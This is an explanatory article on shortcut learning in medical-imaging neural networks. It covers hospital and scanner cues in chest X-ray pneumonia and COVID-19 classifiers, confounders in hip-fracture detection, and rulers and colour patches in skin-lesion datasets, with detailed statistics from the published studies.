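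The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own patients. Pooling therefore hardly helped the network tell sick from healthy patients at the same hospital, and nearly all the gain came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

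If one picks a random image with pneumonia and a random image without, both come from the same hospital only 25% of the time. In 73% of pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. To reach an overall AUC of 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98% or more of those pairs correctly. In less than 2% of pairs, the hospitals are reversed, so ranking by hospital would give the wrong order. A network could get all of these wrong and lose less than 0.02 of its AUC.

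A network can score high on the pooled set without having learned the hospitals' pneumonia rates. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that NIH patients are mostly healthy, yet it scored higher on the pooled set (0.862) than within either hospital. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so their X-rays may simply have looked more abnormal. Training on both hospitals' images raised the pooled score to 0.931, which is better evidence of a shortcut.

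The network trained on both hospitals looks much better at screening when their test images are pooled. With a threshold set to catch 95% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set, it correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia. With a separate threshold set to catch 95% at each hospital, it cleared 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH. A pooled threshold can also hide missed cases at NIH, which supplies only about 9% of the pneumonia images. A network could miss more than half of those and still catch 95% overall.

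### Five cohorts with different pneumonia rates

To test whether the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The column for the hospital alone is calculated from the rates, and the team measured the other AUCs.

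| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | Positives at the lower-rate hospital | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | about 10 | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | about 100 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | about 500 at each | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | about 100 | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | about 10 | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

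When the two training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well on their patients and on Indiana's. As the rates moved apart, its score rose on the training hospitals and fell on Indiana. In the original data, Mount Sinai's rate is about 28 times NIH's, which is between the ninefold and 99-fold cohorts.

In the first two rows, where NIH has most of the pneumonia cases, the network's score on the pooled patients rose from 0.739 to 0.807 and then 0.849. The score should have fallen if the network had only been responding to Mount Sinai patients looking sicker, so it must have learned whichever association between hospital and pneumonia the cohort contained.

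A cohort can also have many conflicting images in total but very few of one kind. With pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, the lower-rate hospital has about 10 patients with pneumonia, of whom about seven would be in the training set. The other hospital has 9,010 patients without pneumonia, who also conflict with the rule, so the total is 9,020 of 20,000, or 45%, compared with 50% in the balanced cohort. Each conflicting group has 490 fewer patients than in the balanced cohort, which reduces the larger group by about 5% (9,500 to 9,010) and the smaller one by 98% (500 to 10).

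A test set with a fifth of the patients would contain only about two of those ten, far too few to test the model separately at the lower-rate hospital. The higher-rate hospital would still have about 200 patients with pneumonia and 1,800 without, so a developer could measure the AUC there and compare it with the pooled AUC. This check is impossible when all positives come from one dataset and all negatives from another, as in the COVID-19 collections that Imaging Technology News describes.

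### What the Indiana results can and cannot show

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled images and 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana score was higher than the network's score within either of its own hospitals (0.733 and 0.805), and higher than the Indiana scores of the two networks trained on a single hospital each. The pooled score was inflated, so the drop doesn't show that the network worked at its own hospitals and failed elsewhere. The within-hospital scores gave a much better idea of what to expect from a new hospital.

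An AUC from Indiana might not show much harm from the shortcut because, as with drains, adding the same amount to every image's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The shortcut can lower the AUC there only if the network has learned less about lungs because of it, or if some Indiana images resemble Mount Sinai's more than others do. Even a uniform increase in scores would distort the predicted probabilities, and a threshold carried over from the training hospitals could produce far too many alarms or far too few.

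Indiana also had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled network's AUC (0.745 to 0.885) includes the AUC of the network trained at Mount Sinai (0.756). In the engineered experiment, the interval for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps the interval for the cohort with a 9.9% pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730). The evidence that unequal rates made the network worse at a new hospital is therefore only suggestive, though the evidence that they inflated the internal scores is strong.

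The hospitals' pneumonia labels were also produced differently. In Indiana, people assigned the labels after reading the radiologists' reports. At NIH, a program assigned them using handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program on them. That program counted a report as positive when the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think this looser standard, along with the sicker patients, helps explain the 34.2%. The table's counts by hospital are therefore exact, but its pneumonia counts depend on how the reports were labelled. Some of the 14,515 Mount Sinai positives would probably have counted as negative at NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can also learn this difference in labelling.

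Radiologists have since disagreed with many similar labels. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) showed two radiologists 20 images labelled as pneumonia from each of two collections labelled by a program. The radiologists agreed with 45% and 40% of the sampled labels from MIMIC-CXR, and with 35% and 15% of those from CheXpert. The samples are tiny, and neither collection was part of the 2018 study. If that study's labels had errors on this scale, the appearance of the lungs would predict the label less reliably, and the hospital would be a comparatively better predictor.

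### Departments and scanners inside one hospital

Training on images from a single hospital removes the differences between hospitals, but similar cues exist within one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network on Mount Sinai's portable-scanner images to tell inpatient wards from the emergency department. It classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The team later found that the wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text. The team noticed this only when they went through the images by eye.

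Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department could serve as a shortcut, though a weak one. There were 28,841 ward images and only 2,235 from the emergency department, and ranking every ward image above every emergency image would give an AUC of about 0.51. The rule "ward means pneumonia" would be wrong on 57% of the images. A cue may be of little use even when a network can detect it perfectly. The danger would be greater where pneumonia rates differ more between departments, as they might between intensive care and an outpatient clinic.

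Portable scanners are a separate cue, because doctors order portable X-rays for patients too sick to get out of bed, as Zech explains in a blog post about the study, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* Heatmaps from a network trained on NIH images showed that the printed word "PORTABLE" raised its score for an enlarged heart. For one patient with signs of pneumonia, the network gave a fairly high pneumonia score, although the suspicious part of the lung lowered that score and the lower edge of the image raised it most.

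Doctors everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, so this shortcut could also work at a new hospital, and an external test might not reveal it. The NIH collection does not record which images are portable, so someone would have to label them by hand to fill in a four-cell table for this cue, as was done for drains.

A team with some of the same members did have such records for hip X-rays. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 images with details of the patient and of the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. They fed each image through a network trained on everyday photographs, then trained simple classifiers on its output. One classifier identified the scanner model with an AUC of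 1.00. Another detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, while a model given only the details of the hospital's procedures reached 0.89.

The team then looked for counterexamples in their test set, which had 207 images with a fracture and 5,763 without. They picked images without a fracture whose records resembled those of the fracture patients. Picking at random left the AUC at 0.77, and matching by age and sex left it at 0.76. Matching by all the patient details lowered it to 0.67, and also matching by the hospital's procedures lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing. The data had been split randomly into training and test sets, so the training set should have contained about three times as many images like the matched ones.

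A hard test set alone does not explain that collapse. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment on another group's earlier hip fracture network, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although fewer details were available to match on. That network had learned to detect fractures and evidently relied little on differences between scanners. The features from everyday photographs may have been too crude to detect fractures but good enough to identify the scanner.

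A doctor who already knows that a patient has fallen or that the order is urgent may count that fact twice when using a classifier that has inferred it from the image. In the same study, the team simulated this by combining the image classifier's output with the patient details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that learned from both together.

### Whether newer models still encode the hospital

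Recent networks can still identify the source of a chest X-ray. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to distinguish the same four public collections as Dack and Dai. They used only standard views, with X-rays passing from the patient's back to front, which should exclude most bedside images. The network had an overall F1 score of 0.993, where 1 means no errors.

Hiding an image's source is difficult even for a developer who tries. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, trained a network on NIH and CheXpert images without disease labels. A simple classifier using the network's output identified the source correctly 98.9% of the time. When they trained the network with a penalty for output that revealed the source, the classifier was still correct 85.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

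Large public models also keep some of this information. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models released between 2020 and 2026 on X-rays from a collection covering many American sites. Simple classifiers using the models' output correctly identified the scanner's maker (out of 15) for 86% of images and the institution (out of 37) for 47%. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right for 32% and 20%, respectively.

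The 47% accuracy is well above chance but far below the near-perfect results on the four public collections. This test was harder, with 37 institutions to choose from instead of four collections, and it used a simple classifier on a fixed model, which is weaker than a network trained for the task. All its images also came from one collection, so some of the near-perfect accuracy elsewhere may come from how each collection's creators processed and stored their images, rather than from differences between hospitals.

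A model that encodes the hospital does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. *When More is Less* (2023) gives better evidence that models do this. The study combined four public chest X-ray collections in pairs and trained networks for nine labels. In 43% of the settings, a network trained on two hospitals had lower accuracy on its worst group than a network trained on only one of them, even though the second hospital made the training data more like the test data. Balancing the data removed the false association and improved performance only in some cases.

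## COVID-19 X-ray collections: checking how the data were assembled

In the pneumonia study, both hospitals supplied X-rays with and without pneumonia. Few teams working on COVID-19 in 2020 had data like that. Hospitals had released few images of the new disease, so researchers often took positive images from one public collection and negative images from another, usually one that predated the pandemic. A network could then label nearly every image correctly by recognising which collection it came from.

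The most popular source of positive images was GitHub-COVID, a collection of X-rays from scientific papers and from websites where radiologists share interesting cases. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, looked at 201 peer-reviewed papers that used COVID-19 X-ray collections, and 68% used this one. Of the 201 papers, 60% used a collection made before the pandemic, sometimes for preliminary training but more often to supply negative images.

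The review does not give the share of papers in which source and diagnosis coincided. At least 30% must have used both a collection of published cases and a pre-pandemic collection, since 70% used the first kind and 60% used the second. Some of those may have used the older images only for preliminary training. But about a third of the papers used "remix" datasets, which combine several collections under a new name, and the best-known remixes already mixed COVID-19 images from some sources with negative images from others.

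The most popular pre-pandemic collection contained X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou, China. When it is combined with COVID-19 images of adults, a network can identify the COVID-19 images by telling adults from children. Another systematic review from 2021 began with 2,212 papers on X-rays and CT scans and examined 62 in detail. Sixteen of the 62 used the Guangzhou children as controls, and 48 tested their models only on images from the same source as the training data. The reviewers judged that none of the models had potential clinical use.

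### Which cells were empty

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built two datasets for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Dataset I followed the popular approach, taking positives from GitHub-COVID and negatives from the NIH's ChestX-ray14. Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its two parts, PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+, came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team published both.

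| Dataset | Source | COVID-positive images | COVID-negative images |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ChestX-ray14 | 0 (conflicting) | 112,120 |
| I | GitHub-COVID | about 312 | about 96 (conflicting) |
| II | PadChest | 0 (conflicting) | 96,270 |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 0 (conflicting) |

Hospitals took the X-rays in ChestX-ray14 and PadChest before COVID-19 existed, so none of them could show the disease. Adding more images from these archives could therefore never have provided COVID-19-positive counterexamples. BIMCV-COVID-19+ contained only positives, so source and diagnosis were perfectly correlated in Dataset II, even though that dataset was meant to be less affected by this problem.

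Dataset I is less clear. DeGrave and colleagues describe all 408 GitHub-COVID images as positive in the text, but their summary of the datasets lists only 76.5% as positive. If the summary is right, about 96 images were negative, presumably because they showed other lung diseases, and the correlation was one-sided. These images would be counterexamples to the rule "GitHub-COVID means COVID-19, NIH means no COVID-19", but they make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, so the rule would still be right more than 99.9% of the time. They would also be consistent with the rule "NIH means no COVID-19, otherwise look at the lungs", since only an NIH image of a COVID-19 patient could be a counterexample to that.

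### Why tests on the same data found nothing

When all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the other images come from a second, a random split puts both sources in the training set and the test set. A network that recognises the source perfectly then gets an AUC of 1.0 on the test images without having learned anything about COVID-19. Auditing the network's errors wouldn't reveal this, because it makes none.

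Within-source AUC, which revealed the problem in the pneumonia study, can be calculated only when a source has both positive and negative images. No source in Dataset II has both, so the AUC is undefined. Splitting the test set by source and measuring accuracy on each part would not help either, because accuracy would be near 100% on both parts whether the network used the lungs or the corners of the image.

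GitHub-COVID's roughly 96 negatives would have allowed a within-source test for Dataset I, though not with the usual split. DeGrave and colleagues kept 10% of GitHub-COVID for testing, which would include about 31 positives and 10 negatives. An AUC of 0.75 measured on so few images is uncertain by about 0.16 either way. A developer could have repeated the training ten times, holding out a different tenth of GitHub-COVID each time, so that every image was tested once. This would have reduced the uncertainty to about 0.05, which is small enough to notice a large gap between the within-source AUC and the overall one.

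As in the pneumonia study, the overall AUC would not reveal even total failure on these images. The test set has about 25,600 NIH negatives, so ranking every pair from within GitHub-COVID wrongly would lower a network's AUC by only 0.0004.

A much easier check was to list the sources and see which labels each one supplied. This took no neural network or medical knowledge, but it did require knowing where the images came from. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found more than a hundred COVID-19 X-ray datasets and judged that only nine were documented well enough to assess properly for bias. Papers rarely used those nine, partly because none appeared in the literature before November 2020.

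Remixes make the sources harder to trace and can hide overlap between the training data and a supposedly external test set. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe one paper in which researchers trained a model on GitHub-COVID and validated it on a collection from Hannover, apparently unaware that GitHub-COVID already included the Hannover images.

### What images from elsewhere revealed

DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut because of how the datasets were assembled. They trained networks on each of the two datasets, then tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from the other.

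| Trained on | AUC on held-out images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The paper describes the first drop as a loss of half the network's predictive performance. That is right if performance means how far the AUC exceeds 0.5, the score for pure guessing. This margin fell from 0.49 to 0.26. A news article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three researchers worked, makes the different and more dramatic claim that accuracy fell by half.

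A network can do worse on new images for reasons other than a shortcut, and the team tested several. Simpler networks had the same gap, though they might have been less prone to shortcuts. The task might also have differed between the datasets. GitHub-COVID's images came mostly from publications, so they probably showed obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients might have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

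The external AUCs still do not cleanly measure how well the networks recognised COVID-19, because each external dataset also took its positives and negatives from different sources. A shortcut could therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether it had the same association with COVID-19 in the training and external datasets. For example, the patient's shoulder position differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both, so a network using it would also score higher on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

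The direction of the X-rays through the patient would have had the opposite effect. In Dataset I, front-to-back images, which hospitals take when patients are too ill for the standard view, made up 26% of the positive source (GitHub-COVID) and 40% of the negative source (ChestX-ray14). In Dataset II, they made up 58% of the positive source and 5% of the negative one. A network that had learned from Dataset I to associate front-to-back images with negatives would have scored lower on Dataset II as a result.

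### Cues the networks used

DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right side markers, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In GitHub-COVID images, they highlighted arrows and other annotations, which none of the other sources had.

The team also trained a pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and positive X-rays as negative ones. The redrawn images had whiter or darker lungs, a real sign of the disease or its absence, but their side markers and border brightness also changed. The COVID-19 classifiers usually changed their answer when given the redrawn image, so the redrawing had probably altered most of what they relied on. This result does not show how much of that was in the lungs.

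Insertion tests, which work even when a feature is completely correlated with the label, gave more direct evidence. In one test, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. When they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, only about four swaps raised the estimate more. Swapping the markers also changed the estimate for the positive image more than any random patch did, but the network still gave that image a 99% probability of COVID-19.

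In another test, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where the shoulders of COVID-19 patients tended to be. The estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%, a large relative increase, but the network would still have called the image negative. These results come from individual images, so they show that markers and shoulders could influence the network, but not how often they determined its classification.

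Removing the visible cues would probably not have eliminated the shortcuts. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, blacked out everything except the lungs before training on a version of COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled from other collections. Performance hardly changed, either on COVIDx's own test images or on images from elsewhere, where it was still poor. They attribute the remaining shortcut to differences in contrast, noise and overall brightness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) also found differences in sharpness and contrast between COVIDx's positive and negative images, using networks designed to detect one such property at a time.

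### Reversing the labels of one source

Dhont and colleagues had access to a later version of the Valencia collection, BIMCV, which also included negative patients. This allowed them to test what happens when a source supplies one class in training and the other in testing. In COVIDx, all the negatives came from a pneumonia challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and the positives came from five other collections. The team trained four kinds of network on COVIDx's positives and BIMCV's negatives, so every BIMCV image in training was negative. They then tested the networks on BIMCV's positives and COVIDx's negatives.

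The networks found only 4% to 8% of the COVID-19 cases, while random guessing would have found about half. On test images from the sources they had trained on, the same networks had found 84% to 94%.

The team also reversed the experiment, training networks on BIMCV's positives and COVIDx's negatives and testing them on COVIDx's positives and BIMCV's negatives. These networks found 42% to 80% of the positives, far more than in the first experiment, but their precision (the share of positive calls that were right) was only 0.30 to 0.44. With 300 test images in each class, that means they wrongly labelled more than 90% of the BIMCV negatives as positive. So in both experiments the networks gave nearly all BIMCV images the label that BIMCV had carried in training. Their answers on the COVIDx images were more mixed, probably because COVIDx's positives and negatives came from different collections,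 so the networks had not seen the sources of the COVIDx test images in training.

This is stronger evidence of a source shortcut than an ordinary fall in accuracy at a new hospital. A network that had failed to learn to recognize the disease would do about as well as guessing, but these networks did far worse than guessing on BIMCV images, with errors in the direction that a source shortcut predicts.

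### Positive and negative images from one hospital network

BIMCV also allows a test in which the positive and negative images come from the same source. Its X-rays came from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region, and Dhont and colleagues kept only those with a laboratory test on the same day. The negatives included patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The percentages below are the share of images labelled correctly, calculated from the reported precision and the share of cases found. Guessing would give 50%.

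| Trained on | Tested on BIMCV | Tested on COVIDx |
|---|---|---|
| BIMCV (both labels from one hospital network) | 65–72% | 59–72% |
| COVIDx (a different source for each label) | 54–59% | 88–92% |

The second row includes COVID-Net, one of the first and best-known COVID-19 classifiers, which its developers had already trained on COVIDx. It correctly labelled 88% of the COVIDx test images and 54% of the BIMCV images.

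Because BIMCV drew both labels from the same hospitals, its internal score better predicted performance on other data. Networks trained on BIMCV scored about 70% internally and, depending on the network, somewhat less or about the same on COVIDx. Networks trained on COVIDx scored about 90% internally but did little better than guessing on external data.

It did not produce a good classifier or guarantee that the networks looked at the lungs, since heatmaps for the BIMCV-trained networks also often highlighted regions outside them. Infection rates may have varied between hospitals in the network, and sicker patients may have been more likely to have a bedside X-ray. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found no sharpness or contrast shortcut in BIMCV or in two other collections put together by medical professionals, but its method can only find the kinds of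 shortcut it was designed to find.

The task itself may also be too hard. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that most people with COVID-19 do not develop pneumonia. Some patients with a positive laboratory test will therefore have X-rays that show no sign of the disease. The scores near 70% may better reflect how well infection can be detected from an X-ray than the scores above 90% that many early papers reported.

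Drawing positives and negatives from the same region was not enough for Dataset II, because they still came from separate collections and different periods. Each source needs to supply both labels. When source and label coincide completely, software cannot easily make up for the missing images. One common remedy trains a network to ignore the source, but if the source always matches the diagnosis, this also penalises the network for learning the diagnosis. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues knew of no method that solves this extreme case. The later COVIDx CXR-4 release added both positive and negative images from BIMCV, which supplied counterexamples where there had been none.

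### Whether any of the models were used on patients

DeGrave and colleagues trained research models to reproduce a common way of assembling data. Of the published models they imitated, COVID-Net came closest to use. The Allen School reported evidence that several hospitals had installed it, but said it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

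At least one COVID-19 classifier ran on patients' X-rays in real time. RSNA's *COVID-19 Study Datasets (M Health Fairview, IU, Emory, and public sources)* describes the model, which the Minnesota hospital system M Health Fairview tested in a one-week pilot and then from week 8 to week 19. Its training data combined the system's own X-rays with public images, including GitHub-COVID, the positive BIMCV collection and two collections from before the pandemic. Those public sources had the same one-label problem, but the developers also tested the model on X-rays from Indiana University and Emory University. The real-time test does not mean that doctors based decisions on the model's output.

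## Rulers, ink and coloured patches in skin images: an anecdote and the later counts

Anyone who listed the sources of the COVID-19 collections could see which conflict cells were empty. There is much less evidence for a well-known story about skin cancer, in which a network learned to call a lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. The story is plausible because doctors use rulers to record a lesion's size, and they may be more likely to measure one that already worries them.

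Writers usually credit the ruler anecdote to Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page commentary in a dermatology journal. The commentary's abstract introduces two letters about automated diagnosis and does not mention rulers. In one dramatic retelling, Physics World's *deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, a network trained to diagnose malignant lesions was in fact "looking for the presence of a ruler". The story would sound much the same whether the network only detected rulers, as that wording literally suggests, or relied mainly on the lesion and gave slightly higher scores to images with rulers.

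Telling these apart would require counting the rulers in the benign and malignant training images, and testing how the network's predictions change when a ruler is added or removed. Without both, the story is an anecdote. Roberto Novoa, who co-wrote the commentary, trained a network to identify skin cancers on nearly 130,000 images from the internet, according to PBS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Diagnose Melanoma*. If that is the network in the story, its training set could have included thousands of benign lesions beside a ruler, or very few. The researchers who later counted rulers used public collections instead.

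### How common rulers are in public images

Most of the public images come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which also runs competitions in automated diagnosis. The images are mainly dermoscopic, which means they are close-ups taken through a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin.

*The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) gives the clearest count of rulers by diagnosis. A trained annotator examined 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC competitions and recorded hair and several kinds of artifact, meaning anything in the picture other than skin and lesion. Annotators agreed well when checked on a small subsample, and they agreed best on rulers. The last column of the table, calculated from the counts, gives the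 AUC of a classifier whose only input is whether the artifact is present.

| Artifact | Benign images (of 1,000) | Malignant images (of 1,000) | Reported correlation with malignancy | AUC from the artifact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 211 | 287 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Frame or darkened edge | 57 | 251 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Other (ink, patches, gel bubbles and so on) | 201 | 402 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

Rulers are slightly more common in the malignant images, which is consistent with the anecdote. But there are many counterexamples of both kinds, since 211 benign images have a ruler and 713 malignant images do not. The rule "ruler means malignant, no ruler means benign" would be wrong on 924 of the 2,000 images, or 46%.

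The rule does even worse on a realistic mix of diagnoses. Mikołajczyk and colleagues trained their classifier on 26,033 benign and 4,085 malignant images. If rulers were as common there as in the labelled sample, about 5,500 benign and 1,200 malignant images had a ruler, so more than 80% of the images with a ruler were benign. A network that called all of them malignant would make far more mistakes than one that called every image benign.

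In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila had already looked for such correlations in 2,594 images from the 2018 ISIC competition and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection for dermatologists. They labelled the images by hand for dark corners, hair, the border of the gel that doctors spread on the skin, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. None of these correlated strongly with malignancy, and the team called the correlations "modest".

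In the largest count, *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined all 25,331 images from the 2019 ISIC competition and found ruler marks in 3,445 (14%), ink in 621 (2%) and darkened edges in 9,187 (36%). They did not split these totals by diagnosis, so the count does not yet show whether the training data contained counterexamples. Anyone could work out the split for ink, because the diagnoses are public and the team published the ink outlines under the original image names. The split for rulers is harder to work out, because a single file outlines both the hair and the ruler marks in an image.

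The 14% is also well below the 21% and 29% that Mikołajczyk and colleagues found. Their sample included images from 2020, and they counted rulers that were only partly in view. Wegley and colleagues used a program to find the ruler marks and corrected its errors by hand. The difference in samples or in counting methods could explain the gap.

### What happened when researchers added rulers

Mikołajczyk and colleagues also copied five different rulers from real images and pasted each in turn into all 7,530 test images. On average, adding a ruler switched 76 predictions from malignant to benign and only five from benign to malignant. This is the opposite of the effect in the anecdote, and of what one would expect from the counts, since rulers were slightly more common in malignant images.

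The effect varied widely between the rulers. The mean number of switches was 81 but the median was 29, so two of the five rulers must have caused at least three quarters of all the switches. The median is about the same as the 27 switches that the team caused by pasting in ordinary hair. Most of the rulers therefore had very little effect, and one or two had a large one. Those may have covered part of the lesion, or resembled a ruler from a clinic that had supplied mostly benign images, but the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

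Frames, which were much more unevenly distributed than rulers, mostly changed predictions in the expected direction. Adding a frame switched the predictions for an average of 104 images from benign to malignant and for 24 the other way. Thin frames usually pushed predictions towards benign and large ones towards malignant.

A little evidence supports the story's version of the ruler effect. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, used software to paint artificial skin over random parts of ISIC images. In a few cases, the paint covered ruler marks and the predicted probability of cancer fell. But painting over random areas tended to lower that probability slightly anyway, so these cases are weak evidence.

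Heatmaps are also weak evidence of whether a classifier relies on rulers. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin diagnosis using an ISIC collection called HAM10000, reports that its heatmaps consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. The paper attributes this to the heatmap method, which responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. If so, the method would highlight the ruler whether or not it affected the diagnosis. The paper's remedy was to blank out that corner of the heatmap, which removes the highlight but does not show whether the classifier had been using the ruler.

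A network can learn the shortcut in the story if nothing in its training data contradicts it. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) labelled rulers and ink in 35,574 ISIC images. They wanted to reproduce the effects that a Heidelberg team had measured by adding ink marks and scale bars to images for a marketed product, but that product's training data were not public. So they removed one kind of counterexample, benign images with rulers, from their own training data and duplicated the malignant images with rulers many times.

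They tested the resulting network on 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant. Its AUC was 0.999 on the plain images and 0.831 after the researchers digitally added rulers. When they altered the data for ink in the same way, the AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.902. Because the researchers had deleted the counterexamples, these results are not evidence that a network would learn the shortcut from the ISIC images in their natural proportions.

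These counts don't establish what was in the training set behind the original story. Photographs from the internet may show rulers for different reasons than dermoscopic images do, and the habits of a few clinics could make the correlation much stronger or reverse it. Even two dermoscopic collections can differ a lot. Bissoto and colleagues trained a network to detect rulers in ISIC images, and its AUC was 0.98 on other ISIC images but 0.70 on the Atlas. Based on the ISIC counts, thousands of benign lesions in that collection probably have a ruler beside them, so the story should not be told about ISIC images.

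### Networks that did well without seeing the lesion

A collection of skin images can contain shortcuts even when each artifact correlates only weakly with malignancy. In an earlier study, Bissoto's team covered each lesion with a black box that hid at least 70% of the image. Networks trained and tested on the covered images still reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.86 for the full images.

In the 2020 study, the team also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, giving every picture the same background. With the lesion covered as well, the AUC fell to 0.60. Most of the networks' success on the covered images therefore came from the skin and objects around the lesion. The size and position of the black box probably account for much of the rest.

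Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations for how networks could get so much information from backgrounds in which no artifact was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. One is that the networks combine many weak cues. In the counts by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, rulers, frames and other artifacts give AUCs of 0.54, 0.60 and 0.60 separately. If they occurred independently of each other within each diagnosis, a classifier that combined them optimally would reach 0.68 without seeing a lesion.

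Bissoto and colleagues think the other explanation is more likely, which is that people cannot see the important cues, such as slight differences between cameras. This is plausible because the hospital networks described earlier could identify the source of an X-ray from almost any part of it. Some background information may also be legitimate, because the skin around a lesion can help a doctor diagnose it.

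The artifacts were easy for networks to detect. When the team trained a separate network to detect each of the seven, the AUCs on ISIC images ranged from 0.85 for gel bubbles to 0.98 for rulers and patches. With 90% of the pixels hidden, the AUC was still 0.88 for rulers and 0.98 for patches.

### Coloured patches: a one-sided correlation in real data

Coloured patches are oval charts included in a picture to calibrate its colours. Unlike rulers, they appeared in only one class of the ISIC archive images that Rieger and colleagues described. Nauta and colleagues downloaded the images with Rieger's code and published the exact counts.

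| | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8,973 (aligned) | 0 (conflicting) |
| No patch | 10,325 (conflicting) | 2,506 (aligned) |

The plain rule "patch means benign, no patch means malignant" is wrong on 47% of these images, so adopting it would not help a network. But as in the sticker example, no image contradicts the mixed rule "if there is a patch, answer benign; otherwise, look at the lesion".

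The mixed rule also gives the right answer for 41% of the training images without using any information about the lesion. A classifier given only the presence or absence of a patch would have an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for rulers.

### Removing patches and inserting them

Nauta and colleagues trained a network on 80% of these images and kept the rest for testing. It was a research model with the standard VGG16 design, already trained on everyday photographs, and they adjusted only its last layers. They counted a lesion as malignant when the network gave it a probability of about 40% or more. They set the threshold this low to miss fewer cancers.

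To remove the patches, they trained a second network to fill holes in an image with artificial skin. They then compared the classifier's predictions on the same benign images with and without the patches. They also cut patches out of benign images and pasted them beside malignant lesions. They discarded by hand the images where the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

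The table shows the share of images that the network labelled correctly, which is the specificity for benign images and the sensitivity for malignant ones. The last column shows results for a network that the team retrained after removing the patches from the training images.

| Test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch removed | 0.788 | 0.993 |
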